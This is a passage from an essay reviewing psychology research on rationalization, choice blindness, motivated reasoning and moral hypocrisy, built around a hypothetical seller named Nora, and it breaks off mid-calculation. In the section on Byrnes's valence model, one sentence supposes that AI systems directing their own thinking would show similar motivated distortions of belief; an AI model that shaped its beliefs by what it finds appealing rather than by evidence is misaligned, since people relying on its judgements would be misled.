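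Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, measured ratings at the moment of choice. They asked 178 people to choose one snack from each of 50 pairs. One group clicked on the snack they preferred. A second group moved a slider under each snack to show how much they liked it, and the higher slider counted as their choice. A third group moved the sliders and then clicked. On a 100-point scale, the spread at the moment of choice was 6.5 for people who used only sliders and 4.0 for those who also clicked. When they later rated the snacks one at a time, the spread had fallen to 2.2 and 2.1, about the same as for people who had only clicked. If people were changing their ratings to justify a choice they had made, the spread should have grown after the choice.

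The sliders don't show exactly when someone made up her mind. She may have settled on the crisps before she touched either slider. People who used only sliders had to move them apart to make a choice, which could be why their spread was larger. A passing craving might have affected both the sliders and the choice and then faded. Lee and Holyoak report that noisy ratings alone cannot explain their results, but a spread that fades is not necessarily a sign of careful thought.

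Evidence from brain studies is mixed. Lee and Daunizeau cite several studies in which brain activity during a choice predicted how much a person's ratings would change, but also others in which stimulating the brain after the choice reduced the change. They also cite patients with amnesia whose ratings moved apart even though they had little memory of choosing. That finding is weak evidence because it comes from the uncorrected procedure, which Izuma and Murayama note can produce this spread whether or not people remember their choices.

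Some of the change probably does come after the choice, since participants in the blind-choice study had nothing to deliberate about. Lee and Daunizeau put the effect in that study at about 0.07, compared with 0.38 after ordinary choices in related work by Sharot and colleagues. The artefact might account for 0.11 of that 0.38. Comparing separate studies is rough, but it suggests that justification after the fact is the smaller part of the effect.

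The timing determines whether the person is deliberating or making excuses. Suppose Nora is torn between her two posters, remembers that her hall is dark, and takes the brighter one. She acted on that reason, and would be right to give it if asked. If she thinks of the dark hall only after she has paid, giving it as her reason is a rationalization. Her ratings might change by the same amount in both cases, so even a genuine spread doesn't show that she is making excuses.

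People can also change their minds in a biased way before they choose. Lee and Holyoak describe work by Russo and colleagues in which people interpreted new information as favouring whichever option they were already leaning towards. Lee and Holyoak also list similar shifts in legal and medical decisions. Someone who does this is still deliberating, but in a way that comes close to motivated reasoning.

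### From snacks to moral values

A rating of a snack or a holiday, like an opinion on tuition fees, is narrower than a value. Someone who comes to prefer Oslo to Lisbon may still want the same things from a holiday and have realised that Oslo offers more of them. The change in preference may also be brief. Lee and Holyoak cite earlier experiments in which it had shrunk after about ten days, or after 15 minutes if people did other tasks in between.

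The size of the effect in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to moral values, which could be more or less stable than the preferences tested. Most people are surer that lying is wrong than of how much they like a particular biscuit, and Lee and Daunizeau's results suggest that people may revise less when they are sure. But telling a lie can threaten a person's idea of herself, which may give her more reason to revise her view of lying than she would have to revise her rating of a biscuit.

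The idea that people revise their views while deciding seems most likely to carry over to real moral dilemmas, such as whether to protect a friend or be honest with an employer. A person may never have had to weigh loyalty against honesty before, and thinking it through could teach her how much each matters to her. She would then have a good reason to change her view. Nora, by contrast, had a buyer waiting for an answer when she was selling her car, and she probably did most of her thinking about what honesty requires after she had lied.

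Researchers could study this directly by replacing the posters with moral principles. Participants would rate how much various duties matter to them, resolve dilemmas between duties they had rated equally, and then rate the duties again. A control group would resolve the dilemmas after both ratings. Giving everyone new dilemmas a month later would help show whether their values had changed or only their ratings.

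## Choice blindness and confabulated reasons

In the free-choice experiments, people knew which poster or snack they had picked. Since 2005, researchers in Sweden and elsewhere have tricked people into explaining choices they never made, and many participants do so without apparent difficulty. These experiments are some of the most direct evidence that a fluent reason can have nothing to do with the choice it is supposed to explain. But recent work suggests that more people notice the trick than researchers had assumed.

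### Explaining a choice without knowing its cause

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers tended to prefer those on the right. When asked why, they praised the knit or the quality, and nobody mentioned the position. *The malleability of political attitudes* (Strandberg, 2020) describes another of their experiments, in which some people watched a film in quiet and others with building work going on outside. The second group said the noise had spoiled the film, but rated it as highly as the first group did.

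The main objection to the stockings experiment is that position and quality can both explain the same choice. A shopper who works along the row from left to right may find that the last pair feels best. If so, position affected her choice by changing how the stockings felt, and "these felt softer" is a true report of the immediate cause. She missed only an earlier cause that she could not have observed. Nisbett and Wilson also could not show that any particular shopper was wrong, because the effect of position appeared only across the whole group.

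The split-brain studies come closer to showing an individual making up a reason. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. After this operation, what a patient sees on the left reaches only the right half of the brain, which usually cannot speak. In the best-known trial, they showed a patient called P.S. a snowy scene on the left and a chicken claw on the right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His left hand chose a shovel and his right hand chose a chicken. He said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He linked the shovel to the chicken because the half of his brain that controlled speech had no access to the snowy scene.

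Few people have had this operation, and all of them had serious epilepsy beforehand. P.S. may also have been guessing because he was asked. More importantly, he lacked the information because of the surgery. His answer shows that a person can give a fluent, ungrounded reason when they have no access to the real one, but not how often people with intact brains do this.

### The card trick

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues at Lund University wanted a procedure that would let the experimenter know when a reason did not match the choice. In their first experiment, published in 2005, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. The experimenter held up two photographs and the participant pointed to the face he found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the cards face down, slid one across and asked him to explain his choice. On three of the 15 trials, she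 used a second card hidden behind the first to give him the face he had rejected.

Researchers count a swap as detected at the time if the participant objects or shows some other sign of having noticed. They count it as detected in retrospect if the participant says that something had seemed wrong during a later interview, which moves from vague questions to specific ones. Participants in the 2005 study noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. Even with unlimited time to look and two dissimilar faces, they detected no more than 27%. They gave reasons for having chosen the swapped faces, such as "I chose her because she had dark hair". Before revealing the trick, the experimenters asked participants whether they would notice if somebody exchanged their preferred face for the other one, and almost everyone said yes.

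Critics replied that few people care which of two strangers is prettier. So in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg tried the trick on moral questions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half the participants rated general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale.

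The survey was on a clipboard, and some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When a participant turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the board and uncovered statements with the opposite meaning. The experimenter then asked the participant to turn back, read three statements aloud and explain the ratings. Two of the three were now reversed, so someone who had strongly agreed that surveillance should be forbidden appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter repeated the apparent view as a question to prevent misunderstandings.

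Participants corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, including those they mentioned only afterwards. Almost all of those who objected thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Although 69% of participants missed at least one of their two reversals, some of them caught the other, so the failure rate for a single reversal, a little over half, better measures the strength of the effect.

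Hall and colleagues also gave transcripts of the explanations to three raters who did not know the original answers. The raters all agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. This differs from moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a moral judgment they cannot defend.

Strandberg quotes a similar defence from a later survey of political opinions. A man had rated the statement that downloading copyrighted material for personal use should be legal 85 out of 100, and the experimenters' software changed his rating to 10. He said he downloaded things all the time, but when he thought of people who worked in entertainment, "I contribute to their income loss and then it feels really wrong". He ended by saying he felt very split. He may well have had this worry for years, but he was wrong to think it had led him to a rating of 10.

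### Later choices and opinions

If participants defend a choice they didn't make for only a minute, the trick is evidence about how people explain their choices but tells us little about their preferences. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested whether the swap also affects later choices and ratings. Forty people, mostly students, did the card task with three swaps and rated the faces. They then went through all the pairs again without swaps, and finally rated each face on its own.

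Participants chose the same face again 93% of the time when the experimenters had not swapped the cards, but only 57% of the time when they had. They later rated their original choice 1.2 points above the rejected face if there had been no swap, but only 0.2 points above it if there had been one (d = 0.73). Most of the difference came from higher ratings for the faces they had first rejected.

These figures include the swaps that people noticed, which matters because of Chen and Risen's criticism of free-choice experiments. The experimenters decided which choices to swap, so participants' existing tastes cannot explain the difference between swapped and unswapped pairs. When participants missed a swap, they returned to their original choice only 44% of the time. This figure is more striking but less reliable, because people with little preference are probably more likely both to miss a swap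 and to choose differently the second time.

A second experiment with 40 people tested whether looking at a face for longer was enough to make participants like it more. Half held one face from each pair for ten seconds, knowing whether they had chosen it. Those who held the rejected face later repeated their original choice 78% of the time, against 62% for people who had been through a swap. The difference was only just significant, and the analysis overstates its certainty by treating every choice as if it came from a different person. Longer viewing could still account for part of the effect.

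Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, looked for longer-lasting changes in opinions that people might care about more. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, people used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 statements about health care, education and the environment. The software moved two of the marks to the other side of the scale. The experimenter asked all participants to read out these ratings and say what they meant, and asked half of them to explain the ratings as well. Everyone could change a rating. Participants rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later and about a week later, before the experimenters revealed the trick.

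In both experiments, participants accepted about half of the false ratings. The table shows how far their opinions then moved towards the false rating on a 100-point scale, with both experiments combined.

| Average shift after accepting a false rating | Only read it out | Also gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| A few minutes later | About 20 points | About 30 points |
| About a week later | About 10 points | About 20 points |

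A week later, 41% of the accepted ratings in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the midpoint from the original answer. For statements the software had not altered, the figures were 12% and 17%.

The people who accepted a false rating had been less confident of their original answers, so a fairer test compares all the altered statements, including those that participants corrected, with all the unaltered ones. On that comparison, the trick moved opinions by 12 or 13 points within minutes. After a week the effect was still about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second, which is smaller than the table suggests. These averages include many people who corrected the rating and whose opinions barely moved, so the effect on those who accepted it was probably larger.

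The effect of giving reasons is also unclear. Participants who had to explain their ratings corrected about 55% of the false ones, compared with 45% among those who only read them out. But when they accepted a false rating, their views shifted further toward it than those of people who had only read it out. Across all the altered statements, giving reasons made no significant difference to the shift in either experiment. Asking for reasons may have alerted some participants to the false rating and persuaded others of it. How long people talked, from about half a minute to four minutes, did not predict how far their views shifted after they accepted a false rating, so the number of arguments they thought of probably did not matter.

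Two election studies in Strandberg's thesis had mixed results. Before a Swedish general election, experimenters altered the answers of 162 people so that their overall score favoured the coalition they opposed. Afterwards, 10% said they would vote for the other side and 19% had moved from clear support to undecided. In the United States in 2016, experimenters altered ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump to make participants look more moderate. Most participants accepted the altered ratings, and some explained their apparent moderation by saying that their parents had raised them to be open-minded. But their overall ratings of the two candidates did not differ from those of a control group.

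### Whether people really miss the swap

All these experiments rely on participants to say when something is wrong. In December 2025, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues reported in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that many people notice but don't say so. In their first experiment, 41 people repeatedly judged which of two colour photographs had scored higher in a competition. On eight of 30 trials, the computer then spent five seconds showing them the photograph they had not chosen, and asked them to explain why they had chosen it.

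Participants objected to 56% of these swaps at the time. After the experimenters revealed the trick, participants picked out 84% of the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30 pairs, including more than four-fifths of those they had not objected to. They wrongly picked out only about 3% of the other pairs. They may have inferred some of the swaps afterwards, since a person who remembers praising one photograph but still prefers the other can work out that there was a swap. However, 30 of the 41 participants had already mentioned the swaps when asked whether they had noticed anything special, before they learned what the study was about.

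Ten people never objected during the task. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. Confabulation has to be sincere, so someone who knowingly makes up a reason because the task seems to require it is not confabulating.

Grassi and colleagues also recorded pupil size in this experiment and in a second one, which used faces and had 23 participants. Pupils widen when people are surprised, and they widened on swapped trials whether or not participants had reported the swap. Johansson and colleagues had cited the opposite result from their own laboratory, where pupils widened only when people detected the swap. They took this as evidence that people who didn't report a swap were unaware of it, and as a reason to doubt that dissonance was causing the change in preferences. The new finding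 weakens both arguments.

The study does not establish how many people missed the swaps in earlier studies. Eight swaps give participants more chances to become suspicious than two or three do, and looking at the wrong picture for five seconds makes the swap easier to spot. A computer error is also easier to believe in than a photograph that changes in someone's hand. But even on the first swap, 24% of participants objected at the time, while 76% identified it later. Counting only those who speak up as having noticed probably overstates choice blindness by a wide margin, at least in computer tasks like this one.

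Silent noticing explains the later changes in opinion less well. In the political experiments, people who corrected a false rating hardly changed their opinions. If most of those who accepted one had also recognised it as false, they would have had to keep up the pretence on a paper questionnaire a week later. More plausibly, some of them noticed and did not mind, because they had never felt strongly about the question.

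Other participants may notice the swap but say nothing out of politeness. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues interrupted a computer version of the face task with a fake Windows error (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, 2025). An actor playing the experimenter then either fixed it confidently or said he didn't really know how. On the next swap, 44% of participants who had met the incompetent experimenter clicked a button to report that they had chosen the other card, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last swap, the three groups no longer differed significantly. Two further experiments, with 41 and 442 people, found smaller differences that also faded.

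A bungling experimenter could make people feel freer to complain, or make a mistake seem more likely, so that they trusted their own memory over the screen. Marchant and colleagues lean towards the second explanation but could not rule out the first. Either way, most participants still did not press the button, although it was on the screen every time and they did not have to contradict anyone aloud. Personality tests also give little support to politeness as an explanation, since people who score high on compliance or on wanting to make a good impression do not seem to accept more swaps.

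How firmly someone holds a particular opinion best predicts whether they will catch a swap. In the two political experiments, participants' average confidence was 70 and 77 out of 100 for the ratings they corrected, and 56 and 58 for those they accepted. Children caught 80% of swaps when they were choosing between brands of chocolate. General commitment predicts detection much less well. People who told Hall and colleagues that they had strong moral views caught no more reversals than others, and political involvement made no difference in the second political experiment. In that experiment, people who did well on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers caught more false ratings, although this could be because they remembered their own answers better.

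Weak opinions therefore explain much of choice blindness, but not all. In the moral survey, participants missed nearly a third of the reversals even when their original rating was 1 or 9. Either some people who choose the ends of a scale feel less strongly than their rating suggests, or a strong opinion is not enough to make people distrust what seems to be their own answer.

### A mistaken choice or a changed one

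Suppose Nora takes part in a survey like this and strongly agrees that private sellers should disclose known faults. The clipboard reverses the statement, and she explains to the experimenter that buyers ought to do their own checks. Philosophers disagree about whether she has changed her mind. Some say she still thinks sellers should disclose faults and is wrong about what she answered. Others say she has changed her mind, so she is right about what she thinks now and wrong only in believing that she thought the same five minutes ago.

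Those who favour the second account point out that we usually believe people who sincerely tell us what they prefer and give sensible reasons for it. Nora's different answer earlier doesn't prove that she is mistaken now, since people change their minds. Participants in the face experiments also often went on to choose the face they had defended, which fits this account. Grassi's experiments weaken the first argument by casting doubt on the sincerity of some explanations. The later choices show that a preference had changed by the time they were made, but not that it had already changed when the person began to explain.

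The two accounts could also describe successive stages. Nora might first misremember her answer, then defend the misremembered version, and end up persuaded by her own defence. Her self-model would be wrong at first, and her preference would change only later. To test this, experimenters could skip the request for reasons with some participants and give everyone a related decision straight after the swap, preferably one that requires them to give something up. If Nora had already changed her mind, she should act on her new view whether or not she had defended it.

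The original face experiment and the moral survey show only that people will defend a report they never made, because the researchers revealed the trick without checking whether anything had changed. The American election study also shows only this, since its researchers did check and found no wider effect. The later face experiments are the best evidence of a revised preference, because participants chose again without being misled, but they did so soon after the swap and were judging the looks of strangers. The 2018 political experiments show that a changed report can last a week. By then it probably reflects what people believe about their own opinions, though some may have remembered the false rating, and nobody observed whether they acted differently.

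Researchers have not yet done the same kind of follow-up with reversed moral principles. Strandberg and colleagues suggest testing whether people would become more altruistic, fair or patriotic after adopting and defending false beliefs about their own values.

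## How motivated reasoning selects moral principles

In Hall and colleagues' survey of moral opinions, the experimenters decided which principle a participant would end up defending. In ordinary life, the person who needs a principle usually has a stake in which one she finds. After the sale, Nora could think of several: sellers owe buyers the truth, buyers should check what they buy, and people have to look after their own families. She did not invent any of these, and most people accept all of them to some degree. Her wish to have done nothing wrong could therefore change her verdict by affecting which principle came to mind first, without changing the principles she accepts.

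### Building a case

According to Kunda, people who want to reach a particular conclusion search their memory for beliefs and rules that support it, and may combine them into new beliefs that support it better. Their case still has to seem reasonable to them, which limits what they can conclude.

Kunda, Sanitioso and Fong led some students to believe that extraversion helps people succeed academically, and others that introversion does. Both introverts and extraverts described themselves as more extraverted when extraversion seemed useful, but the shift was limited, and the extraverts still rated themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did. In related studies, students who had heard that introversion was desirable recalled more times when they had acted introverted, and recalled them faster. These results could also have a cause other than wishful thinking, because a student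 who already thinks of herself as successful, and learns that successful people tend to be introverts, has some reason to suspect that she is one.

Vague descriptions leave more room for motivated reasoning than precise ones. Kunda cites work by Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg, who found that people are more likely to rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits, such as sensitivity, than on clear ones. If each person defines sensitivity by what she is good at, everyone can count as unusually sensitive by her own definition. When the researchers supplied specific definitions, the tendency shrank.

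The meaning of honesty is at least as flexible as that of sensitivity. Nora can judge her honesty by the debts she has repaid and the friends she has refused to flatter, but she has no such freedom about whether the engine overheated twice. Because values can conflict, she can also leave her idea of honesty unchanged and decide that her family's need for the money mattered more. A dispassionate observer could show her that she had a fact wrong, but would find it much harder to show that she had given her family's need too much weight.

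### Where desire enters

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a possible mechanism in *Valence & Beliefs*. On his account, the brain contains a world-model that constantly predicts what the senses will register and corrects itself when it is wrong, regardless of what the person wants. If someone hopes her wallet is full of cash but opens it and finds nothing, she believes it is empty.

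A separate system decides what to do and what to think about. It assigns each thought a valence, roughly how appealing the thought is, and keeps appealing thoughts while dropping unappealing ones. Desire can therefore influence belief indirectly, because a person's decisions about what to read, whom to talk to and what to dwell on determine what her world-model learns from. Byrnes imagines wanting to believe that socialists are violent. He could not believe it simply by deciding to, but he could search for news stories about violent socialists, read the top 50, and avoid thinking too hard about what he was doing. His world-model would learn from those stories in the usual way, and he would end up sincerely believing it.

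The avoidance can start before a person sees any evidence. People learn from experience that taking a good objection seriously may leave them in doubt. If they would hate to be in doubt, they also dislike the thought of reading the objection and tend not to read it.

How pleasant a thought is also affects how long people keep looking for ideas. Someone who wants to open a coconut keeps the pleasant thought of an open coconut in mind, which makes it pleasant to keep looking for a method. An engineer looking for flaws in her own design has to keep imagining that it will fail, so she will stop as soon as she has an excuse. Nora, likewise, finds it more pleasant to look for reasons why the lie was acceptable than for reasons why it was wrong. She may end up with more reasons on her own side simply because she spent longer looking for them.

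Byrnes also describes a route that requires no search, in which people sort things into categories partly by how they feel about them. Someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology, for example, is likely to say that Scientology isn't really a religion. "Lie" is probably such a category, since most people use the word for something bad. If Nora doesn't feel bad about what she told the buyer, it will seem less like a lie to her.

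Byrnes supports the model with everyday examples and a general theory of how brains learn, not with experiments on moral judgement. He also admits an exception, in which a parent whose child is late home keeps imagining accidents even though the thought is horrible. He attributes this to involuntary attention, which valence does not control. Guilt may hold a person's attention in the same way, in which case the model will overstate how easily people can avoid thinking about what they have done. Byrnes expects similar distortions in any AI system that can direct its own thinking.

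Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, puts desire at a later point. In his model, the mind first works out how probable each hypothesis is, using Bayes' theorem to combine its earlier beliefs with the new evidence. It then unconsciously calculates what it stands to gain from accepting each one:

value of accepting a belief = (payoff if it is true × probability that it is true) + (payoff if it is false × probability that it is false)

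The person consciously believes the hypothesis with the highest value, and her confidence depends on how far its value exceeds that of the alternatives. Rigoli gives the example of someone for whom accepting climate change is worth 10 if it is real and 2 if it is not. If the evidence gives a 20% chance that it is real, accepting it is worth 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If denying it is worth 2, she will believe in climate change.

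Suppose, using invented numbers, that Nora's evidence makes it 80% likely that honesty covers car sales. Believing this is worth 2 to her if it is true and 0 if it is false. Believing the opposite is worth 9 if she is right and 1 if she is wrong. The expected values of the two beliefs are 1.6 and 2.6, so she concludes that honesty does not cover car sales. She would change her mind only if the probability rose above 90%.

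If experimenters controlled everything a person read and thought about, they would largely prevent biased belief on Byrnes's account, but not on Rigoli's. Hutmacher and colleagues describe an unsettled debate on this point. Some studies find that people revise their beliefs more after welcome news than after unwelcome news, but critics suspect a statistical artefact. Others propose that wishes can affect only how people select and handle information beforehand, not the revision itself, which is closer to Byrnes's view.

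Rigoli's formula also omits Kunda's requirement that a person be able to justify what she believes, so a large enough reward could outweigh almost any evidence. But the formula shows why moral principles might be especially exposed to motivated reasoning. If a belief is equally rewarding whether it is true or false, the probabilities drop out of the calculation and evidence makes no difference. Byrnes points out that people rarely fool themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella, because they will get wet if they are wrong. Someone who is wrong about what she owes to strangers faces no comparable consequence.

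### Avoiding the information

A person can keep a principle and still act against it if she does not find out that it applies. In 2007, Dana, Weber and Kuang had people choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 each. Only 26% took the $6. In another version, the chooser's amounts stayed the same, but a random draw had determined whether the stranger's amounts were swapped. If they were, taking the $6 was better for both people. Choosers could find out for free by clicking a button, but about half didn't. When the amounts had not been swapped, 63% took the $6, including everyone who had not clicked.

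Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, wondered whether people had simply not bothered to click. They replaced the button with two folders, one of which revealed the stranger's payoffs, so that looking and not looking took equal effort. Even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. With 54 students, half of whom made the choice, the selfish share rose from 22% to 78%. But 60% of those who looked and saw that taking the extra dollar would cost the stranger $4 still took it, compared with 25% in the original experiment. Either percentage could easily be off, because each group was so small.

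The general pattern has held up in much larger samples. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 56 treatment effects from 6,531 participants. 40% avoided the information, and altruistic choices fell by 15.6 percentage points compared with when people had the information, less than half of the 37-point fall in the original experiment.

It is less clear why people avoid the information. Vu and colleagues see signs that people are looking for an excuse that protects their self-image. Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested this with a control group whose members divided the money between two other people. These members had no money of their own at stake, so they could look and then do whatever seemed right, but many still did not look. Across four studies, all of which replicated the original result, image concerns explained at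 most 19% to 34% of the avoidance. They suggest that laziness, inattention, confusion and a dislike of choosing between people may explain the rest. They add that someone who skips the information out of laziness may still enjoy the excuse that not knowing gives her.

Having an excuse, even a genuine one, does not mean that a person has changed her principles. Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues (2024), in *What's moral wiggle room?*, point out that Dana and colleagues did not separate two explanations. Uncertainty might give people an excuse for being selfish, or it might make them think that fairness requires less in that situation. In the first case, a person still believes that she should not take $4 from a stranger to gain $1, and avoids learning that she is doing so. Only in the second has she changed her principle, though her choice would look the same in both cases.

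### Batson's coin

*In a Very Different Voice*, a 1997 paper by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues, came closer to showing people apply a principle and cheat on it. The researchers asked students to divide two tasks between themselves and another participant. One task was pleasant and could earn a raffle ticket, and the other was dull and earned nothing. Of 20 students, 16 gave themselves the better task, although only one said afterwards that this had been moral. In the next study, the researchers suggested tossing a coin. Ten of the 20 students did, and nine of them ended up with the better task. If all ten had followed a fair coin, the chance of at least nine getting the better task would have been about 1%.

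Sie (2015), in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, reports how students rated the morality of their own conduct on a nine-point scale. Those who took the better task after tossing the coin rated themselves 7.11 on average, compared with 3.56 for those who took it without tossing. Some of those who tossed had won fairly. In a later study, the researchers labelled the sides of the coin so that nobody could misread it, and secretly watched. Students who tossed the coin and ignored the result rated themselves at 5.56, compared with 3.89 for those who had not tossed it. Tossing the coin seems to have reassured them a little, though students chose for themselves whether to toss, so the groups may have differed to begin with.

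The cheating disappeared when the researchers put a mirror in the room to make students more aware of themselves. In another experiment, reported in *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), Batson and colleagues kept the mirror but did not mention any standard of fairness beforehand. The mirror then led students to bring their standards into line with their behaviour, and they acted less morally. According to Sie, four of the 14 students in this group said that the most moral thing was to give oneself the better task, and five said that there was no morally right way to divide the tasks. (Her counts for the group add up to 15, so one must be wrong.) Nobody in the earlier experiments had said that giving oneself the better task was the most moral choice. Of all Batson's results, this one looks most like people adopting a moral principle because it serves their interests.

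Sie doubts, however, that the students had done anything wrong. If you kneel to help someone pick up spilled groceries and spot a bracelet before the next helper arrives, few people would say that you must toss a coin for it. By raising the question of fairness, the experimenters may have prompted students to endorse a rule that they do not, and need not, live by. If so, the students who saw nothing wrong with taking the better task may have described their real values more accurately than the other students did.

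There is also some doubt about whether people in such experiments deceive themselves. *Moral hypocrisy: Self-deception or impression management?* reports four studies with 320 participants, who divided money instead of tasks. They were willing to let a coin decide only if they could fudge the result. This suggests that they knew what they were doing. If so, people who rate their own conduct as moral in these experiments may just be trying to look good.

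Batson's groups were small, and a related finding is now in doubt. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (Robertson et al., 2024) repeated a 2007 study in which people were more forgiving of a transgression by a member of their own group. FORRT's atlas of replications records the attempt as a failure in its entry on *Moral Hypocrisy*. The 2007 study didn't involve a coin flip, so the failure is not direct evidence against Batson's findings, but it is a reason to repeat his experiments with hundreds of people.

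### Choosing among principles

In 2009, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues studied people whose stake in a moral question was political rather than financial. They asked participants whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one man to save a larger number of people. The man had a stereotypically white American name for some participants and a stereotypically black one for others. Liberals were more likely to say that the consequences justified the sacrifice when the name sounded white. More conservative participants showed no such difference, but in another of their studies, conservatives were more accepting of unintended civilian deaths when the civilians were Iraqi than when they were American.

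Another study gave people both versions of the sacrifice in turn. Liberals' first answers again depended on the man's name, but their second answers matched their first. If they had thought his race was a good reason to treat the cases differently, they could have said so once they had seen both. Instead, they seem to have believed they were applying a general rule, and they used the rule they had chosen in the first case to decide the second. They may also have wanted to avoid looking biased.

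Research on moral dumbfounding suggests that people can do without a principle, whereas everything above assumes that they feel some need for one. Around 2000, Haidt, Björklund and Murphy interviewed students about stories such as one in which a brother and sister have sex once, in secret, using contraception, and come to no harm. Many students said it was wrong and gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as the risk of birth defects. When the interviewer pointed this out, they dropped the reasons but kept the verdict, and some admitted that they could not explain it. This is hard to reconcile with Kunda's account, which predicts that people who cannot build a case for a conclusion will give it up.

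In 2015, Royzman, Kim and Leeman argued that the students did have defensible reasons. Many participants do not believe that the brother and sister would come to no harm, and an interviewer does not refute a reason by ruling it out. Once Royzman and colleagues took account of such doubts, very few people still looked dumbfounded. McHugh and colleagues replied that people who appeal to harm here often fail to apply the same principle elsewhere, which makes the appeal look more like a rationalization. The dispute has limited bearing on Nora's case because the students, unlike her, had nothing to gain from their verdicts. It does suggest that talking her out of one excuse might not change her view of the sale.

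### Wishes and earlier beliefs

Sceptics have long argued that supposedly motivated conclusions may just reflect what people already believed. Kunda called this the most damaging criticism of the early research. People who think a policy works usually also want it to work, so if they dismiss a study in which it had no effect, the cause could be either the belief or the wish. It can also be reasonable to look harder for flaws in evidence that contradicts a well-founded view.

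Hutmacher and colleagues describe an attempt to separate the effects of beliefs and wishes. Celniker and Ditto (2024) asked people whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it, and then had them judge the methods of a fictitious study. Only some participants knew the study's results. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to biased judgements. The separation is incomplete, since people may have believed the policy worked partly because they wanted it to.

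This objection is weaker against Dana and colleagues' experiment. If researchers decide at random who can avoid the information, both groups should start with about the same beliefs about fairness. Assigning the names in Uhlmann and colleagues' stories at random should also balance earlier beliefs, although a sceptic can say that the names themselves brought different beliefs to mind.

Over time, the distinction between wishes and earlier beliefs may break down. Hutmacher and colleagues note that relying on what one already believes is only as reasonable as the way one came to believe it. Suppose Nora decides, for bad reasons, that honesty does not cover private sales. A year later, a friend asks her whether to mention the damp in a flat he is selling. She has nothing at stake, but she can still give a lenient answer because it is now what she believes.

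These experiments provide little evidence on whether people carry a bent principle forward like this, as opposed to bending it once. Dana and colleagues recorded choices rather than principles. Batson recorded his students' standards, but only immediately after they had divided the tasks. Uhlmann and colleagues found that people kept applying a principle in a case that should have pushed them the other way, but only from one question to the next.

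If a principle did change permanently, the person might not be able to tell by looking back. Kunda describes an experiment by Ross, McFarland and Fletcher, who persuaded some people that brushing their teeth was bad for them and others that it was good. In what appeared to be an unrelated study, those told it was bad remembered brushing less often recently. Kunda suggests that their attitudes may have changed without their noticing, and that they then inferred their past behavior from their new attitudes. Nora might likewise remember always having been relaxed about what sellers say.

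## Rationalization as inference from one's own behaviour

Nora was never certain how much she valued honesty, and her lie for £900 gave her some evidence. A friend who had watched her tell it would reasonably have revised his opinion of her, and it is not obvious why she should not make the same inference. Although it is easy to suspect that she changed her view of honesty because the change suited her, she may have been learning from what she did.

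### Bem's self-perception theory

In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people work out their own attitudes much as they work out other people's. As Cushman describes the theory, Bem assumed that people cannot observe the mental processes behind their own behaviour. But others reward them for explaining it in terms of what they think and want, so they make their best guess from what they see themselves do. Someone who notices that she blushes around a colleague may conclude that she is falling in love.

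Bem offered this as an alternative to dissonance theory, and it explains Festinger and Carlsmith's result without assuming that the students felt any discomfort. A stranger who heard a student praise the peg-turning for $20 would attribute the praise to the money. If the student had done it for $1, the stranger might suspect that he had enjoyed the task. On Bem's theory, the student reasons about himself as the stranger would, so he rates the task higher if he was paid $1 than if he was paid $20. The philosopher Neil Levy explains the essay experiments in the same way.

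According to Bem, only the student's perception of his attitude changes. His self-model now includes a liking for the pegs, but he would be no keener to turn them again. Cushman thinks Bem was wrong about this and about the discomfort, because people report that dissonance is unpleasant and later choose more often what they chose before. Both pieces of evidence look weaker now than in 2020. The essay writers in the 2024 replication felt uncomfortable, but their discomfort did not explain their change of attitude. In Alós-Ferrer and Granic's experiment, an earlier choice had almost no effect on later ones.

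The replication is also hard for Bem's account to explain. If people discount what they do under instruction, the students who were told to write should have changed their minds less than those who were free to refuse, but they changed just as much.

Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones suggest that the two theories apply to different cases. When an act doesn't conflict with anything a person feels strongly about, she can calmly infer her attitude from it. When it does, she feels bad and tries to protect whichever belief or commitment she holds most firmly. On this view, someone wondering whether she likes jazz is probably inferring her attitude, while Nora probably has something to protect because she thinks of herself as an honest person.

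### How much one lie should count

Suppose that before the sale Nora gives even odds that she values honesty strongly. If she does, the probability that she lies to the buyer is 0.1. If she does not, it is 0.6. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that she values honesty strongly, given that she lied:

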